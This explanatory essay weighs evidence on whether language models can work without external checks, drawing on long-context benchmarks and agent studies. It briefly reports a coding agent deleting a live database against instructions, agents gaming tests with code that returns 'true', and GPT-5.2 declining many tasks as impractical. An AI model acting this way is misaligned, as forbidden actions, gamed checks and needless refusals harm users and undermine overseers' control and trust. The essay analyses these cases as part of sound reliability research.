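# Can language models' long reasoning, self-correction and planning be trusted without external checks?

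## What would it mean to trust a model's work without an external check?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. People use language models to summarise case files, sort complaints, answer legal questions and write software, and some of that output goes into use before anyone has read it. Whether that is wise depends partly on how often the models make mistakes, and at least as much on what happens to those mistakes afterwards.

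Many of the strongest current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning can include false starts and alternative answers, and it helps most with mathematics, programming and other problems that can be broken into steps.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next command. An agent can therefore take a wrong action as well as write a false sentence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

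Everything a model takes in at once has to fit in its context window, including the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far, the results of any tools and the answer as the model writes it. Developers measure the window in tokens, or word pieces. *Context windows*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a limit of a million tokens for the current ones. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*. Even within that limit, the programmers' guide warns, accuracy and recall fall as the text grows.

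### A ladder of checks

An external check tests a model's output using something other than that model's own judgement. Checks differ in how independent they are of whatever produced the error. From least to most independent, the model can reread its own answer, a second model can read it, the answer can be tested against a source document or with a tool, a person can review it, or a sound verifier can accept or reject it.

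A model rereading its own work is not an external check, because it has the same training as before and usually has its first answer in view. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's, with an average blind spot rate of 64.5%. Starting a new session removes only part of the problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected wrong answers from six models to questions about medical images, then had models judge them in a new session without being told which model had written each answer. Models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

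*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives four conditions for an independent reviewer: it has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has not reviewed the work before, does not hold a role subordinate to the author's, and is a different model from the author. The paper's experiment is small (one researcher, 30 pieces of code and writing, 150 planted errors), so the conditions are more useful than the results. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model, and running the other in a new session, raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than 40% of the errors undetected. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

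A second model is a less independent check than it seems, even when it comes from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so better models may not make better cross-checks.

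Adding more models does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer. That answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the majority answer was wrong even though some model had answered correctly.

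Sources and tools add information that didn't come from a model. A search can show whether a cited case exists, and running a program can show whether it crashes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Looking them up would have exposed these errors. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found that self-correction worked well where reliable external feedback was available. It found no convincing success in general tasks where a model had only its own prompted feedback, but this second finding is dated, since it predates most reasoning models.

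A source can also mislead. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current. The answer matches its source exactly, and a technician accepts it. The repair then goes wrong, although no single component has obviously failed.

The technician in that story was a human check that failed. People bring knowledge of the world and of the work's purpose that they did not learn from the model's training data, but they are also slow, expensive and prone to stop paying attention when a machine is usually right. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* recounts how the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary in September 2023 reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had posed as a Viking for a photographer. It adds that some newspapers now have an editor read every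 summary before publication. It also cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57% of managers had fixed or redone work by a colleague who had relied too heavily on AI.

The sound verifier is at the top of the ladder. It is a program that never accepts a wrong answer to the question as formally stated. If a model offers two factors of a large number, a few lines of code can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. It makes no difference how the model found the factors or how confident it sounded. But someone has to state the question in a form a program can test, and nobody knows how to do that for "is this summary fair?" or "is this the right treatment for this patient?" The ladder ranks checks only by independence, so a tired reviewer may well catch less than a good second model.

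### Right on average, right every time, and knowing when one is wrong

Suppose a company uses a model to sort 10,000 complaint letters under twenty headings, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other 500 are misfiled, and nothing in the output shows which ones they are. Someone who checked 200 letters chosen at random would expect to find about ten errors. That would be enough to estimate the error rate very roughly, at between 2% and 8%, but about 490 misfiled letters would remain unidentified.

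Most published test scores measure how often a model is right on average. Checking whether it is right every time requires running the same task repeatedly. For example, two models could each sort 10,000 letters with an average accuracy of 95%. One misfiles the same 500 letters on every run, perhaps because they are all scans of bad handwriting. The other has an independent 5% chance of misfiling each letter on every run.

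Over five runs, the steady model gets the same 9,500 letters right every time. The erratic model gets only about 7,700 right on all five, since 0.95 to the fifth power is about 0.77. The steady model is clearly better for anyone who needs the same letter to be treated the same way each time, but its errors are harder to find. Comparing two of its runs exposes none of them, because it makes the same errors in both. Comparing two runs of the erratic model exposes nearly all of the 500 errors in its first run, because only about 25 letters come out wrong both times.

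A model can also be said to know when it is wrong if some signal in its output, such as a stated confidence, separates the bad answers from the good. This need not involve self-awareness. Suppose there are 500 errors in 10,000 letters. The model flags 1,000 letters as doubtful, and these contain 480 of the errors. A careful person who reads only the flagged letters does a tenth of the reading and misses 20 errors. If the model instead attaches "95% confident" to every letter, the figure exactly matches the share of letters that are correct, but it doesn't help anyone find the errors. Researchers therefore measure the accuracy of stated confidence (calibration) separately from its power to sort right answers from wrong ones (discrimination).

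A model can improve on one of these properties without improving on another. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability, by which they mean how consistently and predictably a system performs. Pan and colleagues count declining to answer, or passing a hard case to a person, as reliable behaviour when the model's reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, even though this may lower its accuracy score.

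### The argument for dropping human checks

The case for letting models work without human review runs roughly as follows.

1. Models reason accurately over large bodies of data.
2. Models catch their own errors.
3. Models carry out long plans.
4. Automated evaluation catches the errors that remain.
5. Therefore, human checks can go.

Some people already work this way. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the security-software company StrongDM whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. According to McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, this became conceivable with a Claude model of October 2024. Before then, errors accumulated in long runs of AI coding until the product collapsed. Afterwards, on McCarthy's account, long runs began to "compound correctness". This claim is a strong form of the third premise and includes much of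 the second.

The fourth premise gave the team more trouble, because its agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with code that just returned "true". The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user wants to get done, and often stored them outside the code so that agents could not rewrite them. It built working replicas of services such as Slack and Google Docs to run the scenarios against. A language model then helps estimate what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user. McCarthy's essay shows that a serious team has acted on the argument, but it gives no defect rates, so readers cannot tell from it whether the approach has worked.

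StrongDM has dropped human review but kept many external checks. Dropping all external checks is a far more radical proposal than dropping only human ones. The argument's conclusion is only that human checks can be dropped.

The premises are also not equally important. If automated evaluation caught every error, the other three would hardly matter, because even an error-prone model would eventually produce good work. If automated evaluation catches little, the other three have to be close to perfect. Most real proposals fall between these cases and rely on layers of checking. In the example of the 500 misfiled letters, suppose the model catches half of them on a second look, and an automated evaluator catches 80% of any set of errors it is given. Then 250 errors remain after the second look, and 50 remain after the evaluator.

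That multiplication assumes that the errors one layer misses are no harder for the next layer to catch than any others. They may well be harder, since models often share mistakes. Suppose the evaluator catches 400 of the original 500 errors, including all 250 that the model had already caught. The two layers together then leave 100 errors, twice as many as the multiplication predicts, even though each layer's catch rate on the full set is unchanged. For this reason, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that they fail independently.

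Evidence for the fourth premise is often weak. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that people who replace human ratings with a model's typically justify doing so only with agreement figures. In the letters example, an evaluator that approved everything would agree with a perfect human reviewer 95% of the time but catch no errors.

Even if all four premises were true, they would not replace a reviewer, who answers for the result as well as catching errors. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a reply to StrongDM, raises an objection that a lower error rate does not meet. It argues that taking people out of code review inverts the way responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation is not ready for this change.

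### Why there is no single threshold

The argument also holds only if the errors that get through are tolerable, which depends on the job. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. The same reasoning shows when a check is worth paying for. If a person can check a letter for $1 and catches every error, checking pays whenever the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds $1. If a misfiled letter costs $5 to put right, the break-even error rate is 20%, so a model that misfiles 5% of letters doesn't need its work checked. The break-even rate falls to 0.1% when a mistake costs $1,000, and the same model's error rate is fifty times that.

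Averages of this kind are misleading when a few failures are catastrophic and the rest trivial, which Pan and colleagues say is common with agents. They are more misleading still when the harm cannot be undone. A misfiled letter can be refiled once someone notices, but a deleted database may have no copy, and a wrong dose cannot be taken back after a patient has received it. So it matters a great deal whether anyone can detect a failure, and stop or reverse it, before it does damage.

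Older branches of engineering set their targets accordingly. Among the standards Rabanser and colleagues cite, the strictest grade for industrial safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. These figures count only dangerous failures, so they can't be compared directly with a rate of misfiled letters. Programmers, by contrast, happily use coding assistants that are often wrong, because a person reads each suggestion before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but, as Rabanser and colleagues put it, "an unacceptable autonomous system".

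A claim that a model is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it says what the model is trusted to do. Pan and colleagues ask that any claim of reliability state what counts as a failure, under which conditions the system will run, and what evidence supports the claim for that exact configuration. For the letters, the claim might be that the model misfiles no more than 5% of typed English letters under these twenty headings, based on a random sample that somebody has read. If the company changes the model or starts accepting handwritten letters, it has to test again.

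## How accurately do models reason over a large body of text they have read in full?

The company with the complaint letters could paste 2,000 of them into a model's context window and ask which customer wrote about a kettle that caught fire. The model could answer from a single letter. But to say how many of the letters concern late delivery, it would have to judge what every letter is about, keep some kind of tally and report a total. Researchers use the term "aggregation" for answering a question that depends on many or all of the items in a text.

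Models have been good at finding a single fact in a long text for some time. In the best-known early test, called needle in a haystack, the tester hides one sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for it. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, point out that a model can ignore the rest of the text once it has found that sentence.

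A near-perfect score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer the delivery question, as some rough arithmetic shows. A model that reads any single item correctly 99% of the time will find the kettle 99 times in 100. If the same model counts the positive reviews among 2,500 reviews of phone apps, about half of them positive, it will misread about 25. Some of those mistakes cancel out, since a positive review taken for a negative one offsets a negative one taken for a positive. But even if the model adds up without error, its total will typically be off by about four, and it will be exactly right only about one time in twelve.

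### How Oolong works

In November 2025, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues released *OOLONG*, a two-part test of aggregation that they have since revised to cover more models.

The first, Oolong-synth, starts from ten existing collections of short texts labelled by category, such as news headlines by topic and film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film. The researchers removed any item that two fairly modest models both got wrong, at most 0.635% of any collection. The remaining items were easy to judge one at a time. The researchers then joined the items into one long text, gave each a date and a user number, and left out the categories.

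The simplest questions are only about the categories, such as which is the most common or how many items belong to one. Others also involve users, such as which of two people wrote more negative reviews. The hardest involve time, such as the month in which positive reviews first outnumbered negative ones. Each text length has 400 scored questions.

An answer that names a category, a date or a user gets full marks or nothing. A count gets partial credit of 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count that is off by one scores 0.75, off by three scores 0.42, and off by ten scores 0.06.

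The penalty in this formula doesn't depend on how large the true count is, which makes it harsh on long texts. About 2,500 app reviews fit into 128,000 tokens. If 1,250 of them are positive and a model counts 1,240, it scores only 0.06, although its count is within 1% of the truth and accurate enough to show that about half the reviewers were happy. So a low Oolong score does not show that a model's counts are wildly wrong. But many of the questions have no numerical answer, so the formula can't explain low scores on those, and on some of them guessing between two categories is right half the time.

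The other half, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast play the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells by hand, which gives the researchers correct totals to check answers against. The players weren't speaking with counting in mind, so the correct count can depend on context. In one scene, for example, the players agree to undo a roll and one of them rolls again, so the two rolls should count as one.

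Because the fans' statistics are public, a model might have memorised them. Bertsch and colleagues checked this by asking three recent models 100 questions without giving them the transcripts. In the best single run, the model answered six correctly, apparently by luck.

Most models score below 50 out of 100 once the text reaches 128,000 tokens. In the revised results for Oolong-synth, Gemini 3 Pro is the only model that scores above 50.

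| Model | Synth, 8K tokens | Synth, 32K | Synth, 128K | Real, one episode (55K) | Real, three episodes (175K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

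### Misreading or miscounting?

Small misreadings can add up to a low score, but they mostly don't explain the scores here. Under Oolong's formula, the 99% reader would average only about 0.4 on the count of app reviews.

Bertsch and colleagues reran four models with every item labelled with its correct category, so the models no longer had to classify anything. Scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points. The gain did not consistently grow with the length of the text, as it should have if misreadings had been accumulating, and it was no larger for the small GPT-5-nano than for the much stronger GPT-5. The models still did badly, although most questions now required only picking out the relevant items and adding them up, which a spreadsheet does perfectly.

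The transcripts gave a similar result. Some questions about the game require specialist knowledge, such as which spells count as minor ones. When the researchers supplied that knowledge, GPT-5's score on single episodes rose by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's rose by 2.6.

The researchers chose items for Oolong that were easy to judge, and complaint letters often aren't. A letter about a parcel that arrived late and broken could go under either heading. Such misjudgements would come on top of the trouble with adding up, so Oolong may well overstate how accurately a model would handle real correspondence.

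Bertsch and colleagues tried giving GPT-5 less text to read, which might help if the difficulty is adding up information over a long text, but its scores fell. Instead of receiving the transcripts whole, the model could search them by keyword, one line of dialogue at a time, and run code on what it found, for up to five steps. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading a single transcript in full, and 18 points lower with two transcripts. The keyword searches may have missed relevant lines. For example, when the players roll to decide who moves first, most of them call out a number without saying "roll", so a search for that word would miss them. Five rounds of keyword search is a crude method, though, so the result is little evidence about how better agents that search and read in pieces would perform.

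### Blank answers, refusals and wrong totals

A model can reach a total in broadly two ways. It can write down a judgement for each item and count the judgements, or it can give a number without writing out the working. A careful person would write everything down, but doing so uses tokens, and every model has a limit on how many it can write.

Many models run into that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, scored below random guessing on Oolong-synth, though it did respectably on the transcripts. Bertsch and colleagues had another model sort 2,400 of its written workings and checked a sample by hand. 56.3% contained no answer, and about three-quarters stopped mid-sentence. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to classify 21 pairs of sentences, discussed them one by one, and ran out of tokens partway through the twentieth.

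Newer models also hit their output limits and return nothing. With 256,000 tokens of text, this happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 64% of Oolong-synth questions and to Gemini 3 Pro on 45%, even though the text filled only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window. When the text was twice as long, Gemini 3 Pro hit its limit on only 11.8% of questions, and the researchers do not know why.

More reasoning does not reliably help. Bertsch and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano at high and low reasoning effort. High effort did better on short texts, but it made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens and did slightly worse at 256,000. With Gemini 3 Pro, among texts of the same length, longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers, though this may only be because hard questions lead to both.

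Other models decline the task, replying that it is impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. Its successor, GPT-5.2, attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5.2 has the lower overall score largely because it attempted so few questions. That low score was a surprise, because GPT-5.2 does very well on a demanding retrieval test from its maker, OpenAI, in which a model has to reproduce, for example, the second poem on a given subject from a long conversation.

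GPT-5 scores well ahead of GPT-5.2 on the benchmark, but a user might not prefer it, because it also gives more wrong answers. Out of 100 questions at this length, GPT-5 would answer about 37 correctly and 46 incorrectly, and decline 17. GPT-5.2 would answer about 17 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and decline 68. Someone who acts on every answer without checking it would therefore make about three times as many mistakes with GPT-5. But nearly half of the answers GPT-5.2 gave were wrong, so they were unreliable even though it declined most questions.

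When a model gives a blank answer or refuses, the person asking knows that the work has not been done and can split up the letters or count them some other way. The 46 wrong answers are more dangerous because they look like right ones. If a model reports that 612 of the 2,000 letters concern late delivery, the person asking can't tell from that total that the true figure is 540.

A total is also much harder to check than a retrieved passage. Someone can check the kettle answer by opening one letter, but checking the total exactly means reading all 2,000, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If a person instead reads 200 letters chosen at random and finds that 30% concern late delivery, the true share is probably between 24% and 36%. That is enough to catch a badly wrong total, but not to tell whether the share has risen from 30% to 33% since the spring, and trends like that are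 often the reason for reading the letters.

### How much of the text matters

Oolong is an extreme case because nearly every line in its synthetic half affects the answer. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) covers a wider range of work. It has 1,500 questions in English and Chinese about real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, including news, law, medicine, literature and computer code. Five strong models drafted the questions and answers, and human experts checked and corrected them. A later audit of 300 questions found 97.3% of the answers fully correct.

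The mainstream models averaged above 80 on retrieving passages and on putting events in order. They averaged 57.7 on semantic aggregation, which includes sorting documents into groups and reporting the proportions, and below 49 on consistency, which includes finding passages that contradict each other, spotting breaches of a rule, and tracking who promised what in a long dialogue.

These averages are on different scales, so they don't cleanly rank abilities. For putting events in order, Chen and colleagues give a mark for each pair of events in the right sequence, so a random order would score about 50. Some aggregation questions require an exact figure, so a guess would score close to zero. Question answering is also an exception to the ranking, because it averaged below 55, lower than aggregation, although half of its questions depend on a single passage.

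A better comparison is between questions that need evidence from across the whole document and questions that depend on one part of it. Chen and colleagues wrote both kinds of question for each of their 11 task types. Every model they compared scored lower on the whole-document questions, by 7.3 to 10.8 points. This gap is modest, and much smaller than the steep drop on Oolong.

The difference between LongBench Pro and Oolong is clearest in the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LongBench Pro, the model scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000. On Oolong-synth, it fell from 88.1 at 8,000 tokens to 25.1 at 128,000. The most likely explanation is that most LongBench Pro questions, even those about a whole document, depend on a manageable number of passages, while an Oolong total can depend on thousands. Doubling the length of an Oolong text doubles the number of things to count. Length is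 therefore a poorer guide to how well a model will handle a text than the number of separate items the answer depends on.

The advertised size of a context window is also a poor guide to how accurately a model reasons over long text. MiniMax-Text-01 accepts up to four million tokens but scored 45.0 on LongBench Pro, below most of the models with 128,000-token windows.

### When the passage has no distinctive words

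Even finding one passage becomes hard when there is nothing distinctive to match. In July 2026, Jain and Velingker of NVIDIA released PredicateLongBench, a benchmark whose central task gives the model about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, which fill 128,000 tokens. The model has to find the one place where five consecutive strings are in alphabetical order. No single string identifies that place, so the model has to compare neighbouring strings throughout the text.

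With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 managed this 97% of the time, GPT-5.4 62% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43%. Jain and Velingker then tested harder versions of the task. When they asked for the longest alphabetical run instead of a run of five, the scores fell to 23%, 12% and 2%. A model can stop once it finds five strings in order, but to be sure that a run is the longest, it has to rule out every other run in the list. Many questions in office work also require checking everything, such as which supplier has gone longest without a late delivery, or whether any contract in a folder lacks a termination clause.

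Near misses lowered accuracy even more. With eight decoys scattered through the list, each a run of five with one neighbouring pair swapped, no model scored above 2%. When the same decoys were placed next to the correct run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% and GPT-5.4 70%. So the models could tell the correct run from the decoys when they were all close together, but not when they were spread over a long text.

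For these scores, Jain and Velingker capped each answer at 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and hitting the cap was the main cause of failure. With a cap of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. Many of the headline results therefore measure what a model can do within a tight token limit, and a customer willing to pay for longer reasoning would get better results.

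However, a larger token budget does not fix every failure. When the researchers used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 10% even with the larger budget. They also retried five questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 had run out of tokens, giving it four times the budget. It ran out again on some, and on the others it wrote between 50,000 and 60,000 tokens before declining to answer.

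### The newest models

All these figures come from models that their makers have since replaced. None of the three papers tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or any version of Gemini 4, and at least one kind of long-text reasoning has improved very quickly.

GraphWalks is an OpenAI benchmark in which a model receives a long list of links between points in a network and has to trace routes through it. In the main version, the model searches outwards from one point and lists the points it reaches. This is closer to combining information from across a text than to finding a single fact, because the links it needs are scattered and each step depends on the last. On texts of 256,000 to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7%, according to jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, while Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, scored 80.0%. Opus 4.6 was the strongest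 model in PredicateLongBench, so that benchmark's results already understated what the best models could do when they appeared.

By June, scores were high even at the full length of the context window. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's own figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On an easier version of the test, in which the model only has to list the points that link directly to a given point, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

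Current models would very probably beat Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4 on Oolong too, but GraphWalks scores cannot show by how much. GraphWalks has unambiguous links, and its answers are lists of points that a model can copy from the text, whereas Oolong's totals appear nowhere in the text. GPT-5.2's results also show that a newer model, or one that excels at another long-text test, is not necessarily better at totals.

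The makers' more recent documents do not provide the missing evidence. The long-context section of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains one benchmark, ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a finished program without its source code and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, and some of its runs filled the whole million-token window. But an agent rebuilding a program can run its code to check whether it works, while a model counting letters without tools has no comparable check. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, which also covers GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, includes no test of counting or comparing across a long text.

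Of the tests in Anthropic's recent results, OfficeQA is the closest to office work. Its questions require finding tables in old US Treasury bulletins and calculating from them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and 67.1% on a harder subset. The model had tools, and the testers had already picked out the relevant documents.

A company can use Oolong's design to test a current model on its own letters. It would take letters that staff have already sorted, remove the category headings, and have the model report the total in each category for 100 letters, then 500, then 2,000. If the totals become less accurate as the number of letters grows, repeating the test with the headings left in would show whether the model is misreading the letters or miscounting them.

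## Do search tools and step-by-step reading make large document collections manageable?

Some document collections are too large for a model's context window. An archive of several hundred million tokens, for example, would fill a million-token window hundreds of times. Developers have therefore built ways for a model to work on part of a collection at a time, so the company with 2,000 complaint letters does not have to put them all into one window.

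In retrieval, ordinary software cuts the documents into passages, compares each with the question and gives the model the few that match best. A search agent writes a query, reads the results and writes another, until it has what it needs or runs out of turns. With either method, the model leaves most of the collection unread. That suits a question about a kettle that caught fire, but not a count of late deliveries, which requires checking every letter in the collection. For counts, a program can cut the whole collection into pieces, send each piece to a model in a separate call, and add up the answers itself.

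### Searching a novel or reading it through

Novels make a good test of retrieval because some models can also read them in full. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,124 questions about 103 novels in English and Chinese. A model drafted the questions using encyclopedia summaries that the tested models did not see, and the researchers removed any question that one of four strong models could answer without the book. Each tested model either read the whole book, received the three 512-token passages that best matched the question, or searched up to eight times, retrieving three passages each time.

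When the book fit in the context window, models scored an average of 10.9 points higher by reading it in full than by using a single retrieval, and 4.4 points higher than by searching repeatedly. The gap was much wider for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 79.6% of questions correctly from the full text, 60.6% by repeated searching and 50.1% from a single retrieval. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did no better with the full text than with repeated searching, so the advantage depends on how well the model can use a long text. These models date from 2025, and the search tool was limited, since eight searches return at most about 12,000 tokens from English novels that average more than 250,000. A better tool might close some of the gap.

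With a single retrieval, every model scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, because even a strong model cannot answer from a passage it never received. Repeated searching widened the range to between 40.3% and 64.8%, and it meant that models could also fail by stopping too soon. Models that tended to give a wrong answer when they could have declined did worse as search agents, and Du and colleagues suggest that overconfidence led them to end the search early.

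### One pipeline, step by step

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a general method for reading text in pieces. The full text is stored in a programming environment, and the main model receives only its length, a short preview and access to that environment. The model then writes code that can split the text and call a language model on any part of it.

The code first loads the letters into an environment that can hold far more than a context window, so length is no longer a problem. But if a letter fails to load, perhaps because it is a bad scan, no model sees it.

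Next, the code divides the text into separate letters, so that each call gets a short text without other letters to distract the model. Cutting every 10,000 characters instead can add errors, because a letter that straddles a cut may count twice or not at all. Even cuts between letters can separate a complaint that "it has happened again" from the earlier letter that explains what happened.

A separate call then labels each letter as being about late delivery or not, so no call can run out of tokens halfway through the pile. But each call runs without access to the others' labels, so one may classify a letter about a late and broken parcel under lateness while another classifies a similar letter under damage.

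The code now counts the labels, which removes the adding-up errors that caused most of the failures on Oolong. Some labels will still be wrong, though, and these errors do not always cancel out. Suppose that 540 of the 2,000 letters concern late delivery and the model mislabels 1% of letters of either kind. It will miss about 5 of the 540 and wrongly include about 15 of the other 1,460, for a total of about 549, which is close enough for most purposes. But if only 20 letters mention a fire, the same error rate gives a total of about 40, twice the true figure.

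The main model can still make mistakes in the last step, when it reports the result. Zhang and colleagues saw models return their plan as the final answer.

### What reading in pieces gains

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 50 Oolong questions with texts of 131,000 tokens. They also wrote 20 harder questions, called Oolong-Pairs, which require listing every pair of users who meet some condition. GPT-5 wrote the code, and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the pieces.

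| How GPT-5 worked | Oolong (50 questions) | Oolong-Pairs (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Wrote code but made no further model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Wrote code that called a model on pieces | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Same, with up to three layers of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Code alone did worse than plain reading on Oolong, probably because a program without a model has to sort items by keyword. Adding model calls raised the score to 56.0. The average cost per question was 43 cents with the calls, 37 cents for code alone and 14 cents for plain reading. A gain of 12 points on 50 questions is about six questions, so luck may account for some of it. The gain on Oolong-Pairs is far too large to be explained by luck.

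Even so, 56.0 is a poor score for a method that adds without error. Zhang and colleagues found that the way a model first divided up the work strongly affected its results. Results also depend heavily on how well the model writes code. Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese open model, rose from 36.0 to 48.0 on Oolong with one layer of calls but fell to 26.0 with two. The researchers blame its frequent syntax errors, which extra layers pass on to the inner calls.

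Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a small reproduction, suggests that a model that can already handle a text whole may do worse when it reads the text in pieces. On Oolong texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read them whole and 60.0 when it used code to read them in pieces. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1, but it scored 0 on the whole texts because it wrapped the correct answers in long explanations. On a simple search for one hidden fact, the method cut DeepSeek's accuracy from 100% to 85% and raised the average time from 3.6 seconds to 89. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, so the smaller differences mean little.

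In one failure Wang reports, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" planted in the text. With two layers of calls, it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and have nothing to do with the document.

### Searching an archive

In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on workplace archives that no current model could read whole. The eight collections contain 9,664 documents and 372 million tokens in total. Each of the 362 questions draws on several files and has a single numerical answer that a program can check. The agent can run commands to search, open files and calculate, for up to 200 turns or an hour.

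The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 54.7%. These scores reflect the harder questions, because Guo and colleagues discarded every question that all three models on a screening panel got right. On 102 of the discarded questions, two models from outside the panel scored 92% and 95%. A comparison with people is more informative. On 40 of the retained questions, graduate researchers with a text editor and a search tool scored 82.5%, while the best model scored 60.0%.

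The software around the model also mattered. On a subset of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with the basic set-up and 68.3% with OpenHands, a more elaborate one. When the researchers instead put all eight collections into one unlabelled folder, its score fell to 38.5%, although the questions and evidence stayed the same.

Nearly all the models failed mostly because they skipped a document they needed, took the wrong value from the right document, or ignored a condition in the question. The five strongest models invented information less often, on fewer than 12% of questions. Some errors were elementary, such as when several models reported growth of 151% instead of 51% because they multiplied the ratio by 100 without first subtracting one.

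### Taking part of the evidence for all of it

An agent may skip a document because it didn't notice there was more to read. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) studied this by keeping the task fixed and adding more surrounding information, such as emails in an inbox or products in a shop's catalogue. They ran 15 tasks in five versions at each of seven sizes. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks when the information ran to 8,000 tokens, 34.0% at 128,000 and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% at 8,000 tokens to 21.3% at 256,000. Claude's decline between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens partly reflects its 200,000-token window, which forced the software to discard earlier text.

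Most agents searched more as the amount of information grew, but only up to about 96,000 tokens. In one run, an agent had to list in a file every product that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent fetched only the first 100, found no match and stopped, leaving the file empty. In another run, an agent collected exam dates from course announcements but ignored those in the emails.

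Other failures involved information that the agent already had. One task required the agent to keep the column names of an existing file, but it wrote its results under different ones. On another task, an agent correctly retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine but later recorded it as 2.46.

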